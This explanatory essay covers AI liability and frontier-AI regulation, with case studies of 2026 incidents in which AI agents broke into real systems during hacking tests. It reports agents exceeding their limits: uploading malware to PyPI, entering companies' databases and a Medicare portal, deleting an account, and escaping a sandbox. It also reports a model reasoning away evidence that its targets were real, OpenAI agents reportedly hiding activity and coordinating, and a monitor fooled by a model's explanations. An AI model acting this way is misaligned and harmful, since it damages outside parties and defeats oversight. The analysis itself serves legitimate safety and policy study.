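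In the ship's case she can work it out, because the danger depended on one visible decision, the order to board. She can restrict the use of unchecked AI output to justify force and still let port officials summarise manifests with the same chatbot. Gradual disempowerment involves no single decision that she could restrict. If 10,000 firms each replace a few workers, stopping one firm would change almost nothing, and stopping them all would outlaw a large part of ordinary business. She might do better with a tax on automated work or a guaranteed income for the people it displaces, neither of which requires her to decide that any particular use of AI is wrong.

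## 2026: AI agents break into real systems, and who answers for it

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI broke into computer systems belonging to several companies and the Australian government. Nobody had told them to attack those systems, but most of the break-ins happened while the developers were testing how well their models could hack, so the agents usually had instructions to attack something else.

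### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI disclosed one such break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test records for others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, added a fourth that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

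In each case, people had told a Claude model to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They had told it that it had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. As is normal in such tests, they had turned off the safeguards that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, realised that the machines were connected to the internet.

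The models went well beyond the exercises:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of software written in the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.
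- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

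In July Anthropic described the three cases it then knew about as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. People had told the models that everything they encountered was simulated, so the models were arguably reasonable to believe it. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's security and the models. In September Anthropic said that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

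### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

The Mythos 5 case changed Anthropic's mind most. Early in the run, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1 per cent of its steps. When security companies' scanners installed its package, for example, the model treated them as participants in the exercise.

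The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent with or without the new evidence. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

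Reminding the model to stay within its task helped only briefly. It stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came just before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because of what it had already done.

Anthropic describes the model's treatment of the evidence as biased reasoning, and its willingness to cause harm to finish a task as recklessness. It judged both to be misalignment, although it found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise. A model can be misaligned without being deceitful, and third parties still have grounds to object to harm it does openly.

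It is less clear whether the model was honest with itself, if that phrase can apply to a model. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Tools that try to read a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive, and found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

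However, the reasoning could mislead other software. One of Anthropic's AI monitoring systems flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's explanations, and about half when the researchers removed the explanations.

### Separating the causes

The PyPI attack had at least three causes:

- **The task.** People told the model to hack its way to a piece of data. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.
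- **The set-up.** If Irregular and Anthropic had cut the exercise off from the internet as they intended, the package could not have reached anyone outside.
- **The model's treatment of the evidence.** Researchers put other Claude models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to the plan, and looked at what each did next. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back in all of them.

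Every model had the same task and set-up, so the difference in results has to come from the models. The comparison covers only a single step, though, and the other models were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had written. Anthropic found a similar difference in longer simulated exercises that the models could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of those runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the exercises was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only when they had written that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these exercises.

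The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar hacking exercise, so a faulty set-up does not explain what the model did there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Giving a hacking agent internet access was risky, and the institute no longer does so as standard. But access was not an instruction to attack outsiders, and the model took no such action in the other 34 runs.

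The tool view can easily attribute both the task and the faulty set-up to people. Together these explain how the model was able to do harm, but not why it dismissed signs that the harm was real. Nobody had asked it to do that, and although it had been wrongly told that it had no internet access, it had plenty of evidence to the contrary.

A defender of the tool view can still trace responsibility to the people who trained the model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on some tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and was rewarded on them only if it accepted this and didn't try to get round the obstacle. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it much more usable. The company now says that leaving out those exercises was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned, although it has not found a single root cause.

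So people contributed to this cause too, but they did so by deciding how to train a general-purpose model, long before anyone applied it to this exercise. Under step 5 of the tool view, the law would deal with the careless test and ignore the decision about training.

### OpenAI's cases

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI says the break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

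Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) says that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, worked together and in some cases tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic found no cooperation or concealment in its four cases.

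Outside researchers described another episode, in which OpenAI agents left messages for each other on a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), when the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after the wiki received visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI. They inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If so, the episode supports the view that people could still control the agents once they noticed the activity.

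The Australian case is the hardest to blame on an instruction to hack, because the agent was researching the cost of public healthcare. On 18 June it entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI and the government disagree about what the agent did. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges access to aggregate statistics and internal file names, while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent also wrote files to a server. Both said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

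The harm was therefore probably small, but neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the intrusion at the time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it in mid-August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. It later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

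### METR's review of Anthropic's reassurance

Companies also publish broader judgments of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment was very unlikely. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

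METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

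The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If METR is right, people were relatively safe in the summer of 2026 because the models could not yet do enough damage. This reason differs from the tool view's, and it weakens as models become more capable.

### Two readings of the same summer

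The columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) drew the tool view's conclusion from these events. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, he argues that the systems were still under human control, but that the people in charge had encouraged their behaviour and stopped paying attention. For example, OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards before the Hugging Face attack. Hiltzik quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

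Hiltzik also cites Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at RAND, who regards predictions of human extinction as prophecies that rest on untestable assumptions. Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that none could threaten extinction without human action. They thought even someone who wanted to cause extinction would face major obstacles.

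Anthropic's findings support much of Hiltzik's account. People made a serious mistake in all four of its cases, and the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three attacks it studied in depth. But "control" is too strong a word for the Medicare case, since OpenAI took about two months to discover what its agent had done. Mitchell's point about blame can also hold even if the model is dangerous. If a virus escapes from a laboratory because someone left a door open, the laboratory is to blame, but the mistake matters because the virus is dangerous.

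The journalist Carl Franzen reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill each other than of AI doing so by itself. But one of his reasons is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. That contradicts step 1 of the tool view, as the similar objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis did. Franzen also expects people to have other powerful AIs on their side, which resembles LeCun's plan to build a second machine to stop the first.

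Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, instead described the events as a "wave of misalignment incidents". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. If careless testing had been the only problem, the companies could have fixed the tests without slowing training. Her larger complaint is that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that good scores may mean only that a model has learned to do well on the benchmarks.

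The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Hiltzik is mostly discussing who deserves the blame and Cotra is discussing how the systems behave. People can be to blame for behaviour they neither ordered nor wanted, as the owner of a badly trained dog often is.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly take the blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

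1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns acts on rules that its makers did not write, and may change those rules while people are using it.
3. So neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict or control what it does.
4. Society therefore has to give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

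The Mythos 5 case partly fits this argument. Anthropic found no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release. But the company had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in reports on earlier models, so it could have expected trouble of roughly this kind.

Matthias also seems to require too much foresight for responsibility. A man who keeps a tiger can't predict whom it will bite or when, but he knows that it is dangerous and chose to keep it. In the same way, developers who know that they can't fully predict a model can be responsible for how they train it, what they connect it to and how closely they watch it. Some gap in responsibility may remain when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. It might then be unfair to condemn anyone, but somebody still has to pay for the damage.

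### Risky agents without intentions

Courts often hold people liable for harm without deciding whether they are wicked. In 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed that courts treat AI this way. Their essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, starts from the problem that many laws depend on what a person intended or knew. Laws against breaking into computers usually do. If an AI has no intentions, and the people who run it don't know what it is doing, a company could escape such a law by having the AI do the work.

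Ayres and Balkin answer that the law should hold the people and companies who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, which compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would do, or make them liable even without fault. Replacing a human agent with an AI should not reduce their duty of care.

A well-known rule of thumb for carelessness shows how this can work. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a person is careless if he fails to take a precaution when:

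cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a firm can spend $20,000 to make sure that a hacking exercise is cut off from the internet (all figures here are invented). If it doesn't, there is a 5 per cent chance that the exercise is connected by mistake. The firm's model would then attack an outsider 40 per cent of the time, doing $5 million of damage. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.4 × $5 million = $100,000, which is more than the check costs, so the firm is careless if it skips the check.

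This calculation doesn't depend on whether the model wants anything, and a lawyer could use the same rule for a leaking chemical tank. But it does depend on how the model behaves. If a better-trained model would attack an outsider only 5 per cent of the time, the expected harm falls to $12,500, and skipping the check is no longer careless by this rule. So a court can't treat every model as the same neutral tool, even if it ignores whether models have aims.

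### Product liability

The European Union has gone further for people harmed by products. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person has shown that it is likely.

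The directive addresses almost exactly the problem Matthias raised. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. The directive's introductory text says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may limit this defence. A small responsibility gap could therefore remain.

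The directive would have been of little use to the victims of the 2026 break-ins. Only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work, so a company whose database an agent has entered would have to rely on other laws. The directive also does not apply to a product that its manufacturer has never put on the market, such as Anthropic's internal research model.

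American courts have started to apply older rules to AI. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. He had been talking with one of its chatbots for months. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling on whether the design was defective.

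Derek Mobley sued Workday in California, claiming that the company, whose software screens job applicants for employers, had discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge let him argue that Workday was legally the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf, because they had given it part of the job of choosing whom to hire. She did not have to decide whether the software had any aims. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

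Air Canada tried the opposite excuse in a small case over its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

### Who pays and where the danger arose

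In each of these rulings a person or company answers for the harm, but that doesn't by itself confirm step 3 of the tool view. The law often makes one party pay for a danger that arose in another, so one party's liability doesn't show that the other was harmless. For example, an employer pays when his driver carelessly hits a cyclist, even if the employer did nothing wrong, because he profits from the driving, can choose and train his drivers, and is more likely to have the money.

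Holding a company liable for an AI agent likewise doesn't settle whether the danger came from the instructions, the set-up or the model. Someone still has to find out, because the remedies differ. Anthropic could prevent another faulty connection by checking its test machines, but to make its next model less inclined to dismiss evidence, it would have to change how it trains the model.

Liability also works only if the victims know that someone has harmed them. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, neither of the two it could reach had noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, they would probably not have known whom to sue.

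## 2021 to 2026: Lawmakers choose between regulating uses and regulating models

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law that came close to step 5 of the tool view, because it sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for. A few uses would be illegal, such as governments scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan would be high-risk uses, and companies selling systems for them would have to test and document the systems and make sure people could oversee them. Chatbots and deepfakes would need labels. The proposal left most other AI alone.

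Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind. A program that screens CVs has an obvious purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't, and this left lawmakers with two poor choices. They could treat a language model as high-risk because some customer might screen job applicants with it, which would also burden people who used it to write poems. Or they could ignore the model until an employer used it for hiring, and then hold the employer responsible for a model they had not trained and could not inspect.

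The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the problem urgent. A year later, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the risks lay in how AI is used, not in the technology itself, and that codes of conduct would be enough for companies that build models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties, and the AI Act of 2024 includes them.

Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission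 can add models below the threshold.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains why lawmakers like this measure. Among models of the same type, more training computation usually means more capability. Training computation is also fairly easy to check, and a threshold exempts small developers, who can't afford that much computation.

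### What applies in December 2026

The Act's rules take effect in stages, and a 2026 amendment changed some of the dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
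| High-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Commission's AI Office would still gain its full enforcement powers in August 2026. So Europe is already enforcing the rules it added for models, while most of the original rules for high-risk uses do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, attributes the difficulties to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations.

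The same regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. This rule affects how companies build their systems as well as how people use them. A provider can break it without intending anyone to make such images, if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The regulation's examples of precautions include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. Companies can still develop the underlying ability to generate images, so the regulation doesn't ban the technology. But it goes further than step 5, under which the law would punish whoever made the picture and would not regulate the training.

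### Ng's motor and blender

Andrew Ng gave the best-known argument for regulating only uses. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* distinguishes a technology from its applications. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender or car built with one is an application. A trained AI model in a company's data centre is also a technology, "essentially a piece of math", and a medical diagnosis program that engineers build with it is an application. Lawmakers can work out what would make a blender safe, but they can't do the same for a motor that could go into many different products.

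Ng argues that the amount of computation used to train a model is a bad measure of its danger, just as horsepower is a bad measure of a motor's. He accepts that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but he says either could drive a dangerous medical device or equipment in a laboratory that makes biological weapons.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng argues that if a law made motor manufacturers liable for any harm done with a motor, they would have to close or make motors too weak to be useful. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but people would also lose blenders, electric cars and dialysis machines. Ng agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is a property of applications, not models. In *Time*, he compares an AI developer to a pencil manufacturer, who can't guarantee that nobody will use a pencil to write something illegal.

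Ng supports a good deal of regulation. He wants safe medical devices and fair lending software, and he welcomed a Senate bill against deepfake pornography. He would also demand more openness from a company whose chatbot has 100 million users than from a research project with 100 users. Basing requirements on the number of users makes sense for disinformation, which does more harm when it reaches more people, but less sense for weapons, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

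He also thinks fear of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from real problems. To illustrate how they could estimate such risks, he multiplies three rough guesses about the next 100 years:

- The chance that a leading AI adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity is 1 in 1,000.
- The chance that other leading AIs fail to raise the alarm or stop it is 1 in 100.
- The chance that it gains the means to kill everyone is 1 in 100.

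The result is 1 in 10 million. Ng says his assumptions are debatable, and the second strongly affects the result. If similar training gave leading AIs the same fault, the AIs meant to raise the alarm might fail too. Changing the second figure to 1 in 2 raises the result to 1 in 200,000. That probability is still small, but human extinction is also much rarer than the harms lawmakers have tried to prevent.

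### SB 1047 and the veto

Ng wrote *Blenders Versus Bombs* to oppose SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It also covered some modified versions of those models.

*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes the main requirements of California's SB 1047. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Such harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

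Ng's comparison with the motor manufacturer fits the first version of the bill better than the final one. Early drafts required some developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that their models would not have certain hazardous capabilities. The legislature later removed the perjury penalty and required reasonable care instead. Kohler and Klaus point out that developers already had a similar duty under negligence law. A developer who took sensible precautions would not have been liable just because a criminal got around them, so the final bill did not require the guarantee that Ng considered impossible.

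Other opponents feared that the bill would discourage developers from publishing model weights. They also argued that national security was a matter for the federal government. Supporters replied that most large developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required.

The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He supported its aims but gave two main objections in his veto message. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

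The second objection is essentially Ng's, but the first supports the opposite conclusion. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law that covers only large models is too narrow, and rules about uses won't necessarily address the danger from small ones.

### Hazards that every use has in common

Governments do regulate electric motors, which weakens Ng's example. The United States and the European Union set minimum efficiency standards for many motors. An inefficient motor wastes electricity whether it drives a pump or a fan, so lawmakers did not have to predict how each motor would be used.

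Some faults in an AI model can appear in many of the products built on it. If a model tends to cheat whenever it has a score to maximise, it may do so in a coding assistant, a sales agent and a laboratory robot. If 10,000 companies build on the model and each spends $20,000 testing for this fault, they spend $200 million in total, and those that find it can't retrain the model themselves. If the developer can test thoroughly for $5 million and fix the fault once, a rule for the developer costs much less. But a fault that appears only when a hospital connects the model to its own records is cheaper for the hospital to find, because the developer would have to imitate thousands of workplaces it knows nothing about.

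Developers can know that a thief could copy a model's weights, or that the model can help with a dangerous experiment, without foreseeing who will use it. So it isn't enough for Ng to show that they can't foresee every use.

In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus compares AI to explosives, which also have good and bad uses. Governments regulate how companies make and distribute explosives, who can buy them and what sellers have to report, without waiting to see whether a buyer will demolish an old building or blow up an occupied one. Marcus also objects that Ng would leave the public to pay for even enormous damage, although a company that can spend $100 million training a model can afford to test it.

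Lawmakers treat some biological materials in the same way. American laboratories must register with the government before they keep certain dangerous pathogens, even for vaccine research. These examples refute the claim that the law should never regulate a thing with many uses, but they don't show that AI models belong in the same group. Most people have no need for anthrax, whereas a general-purpose model has millions of harmless users. The comparison supports strict rules for a few dangerous abilities better than strict rules for everything a large model does.

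### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes a third approach, in which the main rules apply to large AI developers as organisations. It compares these developers to banks rather than drug companies. A drug company can't usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The safety of an AI system similarly depends on how the company trains, guards, monitors and updates it.

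They doubt that training computation will remain a good measure of danger. Around the time of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did much better when it had more time to think, but this extra computation happened after training and so did not count towards SB 1047's threshold. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding, although its training almost certainly fell below that threshold.

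Even the amount of training can be hard to define. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, 2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data, and another 2 × 10²⁵ on a training run that fails. If everything counts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the American threshold, but it is only 7 × 10²⁵ if the data and the failed run don't count. States could disagree about whether the same model is over the limit, and companies would have an incentive to stay just under it.

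A law could instead apply when a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would then have a reason not to look for these. They add that a rule about models could miss dangers elsewhere in the company, such as an employee who sabotages its safety systems or a stolen discovery that lets another country build powerful models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to relying on rules about uses. Users are badly placed to stop a model that might deceive or blackmail them. Such rules can also be very broad. Texas's HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. A narrower definition could avoid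 that result, but the example shows that regulating uses isn't always the lighter option.

Their sample wording would cover any company that had spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. The law could then require regular reports on dangerous abilities wherever they appeared, without defining when a changed model becomes a new one. Stricter versions could require outside auditors or even inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

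A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already know how to treat related companies as one. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They think special rules for the largest developers would still be necessary because they would have the most capable systems.

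### California and New York try again

After the veto, Newsom assembled a group of academics and industry experts to advise on AI policy (Anthropic, 2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places further duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

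These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. Covered developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't contain SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its general duty of reasonable care.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was later changed and is now similar. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted such laws.

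Ball and Ramakrishnan think a sensible intermediate step would be a law that uses computation to decide which companies it covers but then regulates the whole company. SB 53 is close to this, but because of its revenue test, a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and has no customers would be exempt from the duties for larger developers. Their proposal would cover that laboratory, which could have a very dangerous model before anyone has built an application on it.

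### The bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

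| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Let a licensed outside organisation assess whether its precautions are good enough |

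The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal risk test. It covers development and storage as well as use, so a model could count as dangerous before it had any customers.

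The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The company could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it.

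One weakness is that officials could raise the threshold for training operations but not lower it. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a new developer could build it without being covered. The AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission amend its thresholds to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

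The FRONTIER Act would override new state duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, including those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. But it would leave states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. This almost reverses step 5, since federal law would focus on models and their developers while states dealt with uses. The two kinds of law can therefore operate together, and a legislature can pass both.

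Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft sets similar thresholds for harm, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), but would make it harder to stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking one. Outside evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

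In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on security and on AI that escapes containment.

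There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who can stop a model immediately could also use that power to punish a company for political reasons. But a court that has to hear detailed evidence first may be too slow if a model is already spreading between computers. The FRONTIER Act lets the official act first and the company challenge the order afterwards. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

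Neither proposal had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. On 19 November, another bipartisan group of representatives published an outline for a broad AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lawfare also describes a proposal, which the executive branch is considering, for a government-supervised industry body whose rules would bind every leading developer.

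### Autonomous weapons

International negotiators are trying to directly regulate one use of AI, autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons at UN arms talks in Geneva since 2014, but they have long disagreed about whether any rules should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

This effort fits Ng's argument well. The same image-recognition model could help a drone find soldiers or diseased crops, so a ban on the model would also affect farmers. Ng suggests that lawmakers could ban some applications entirely, including certain munitions. A rule about weapons can also address matters that don't apply to a model alone, such as whether a commander can cancel an attack.

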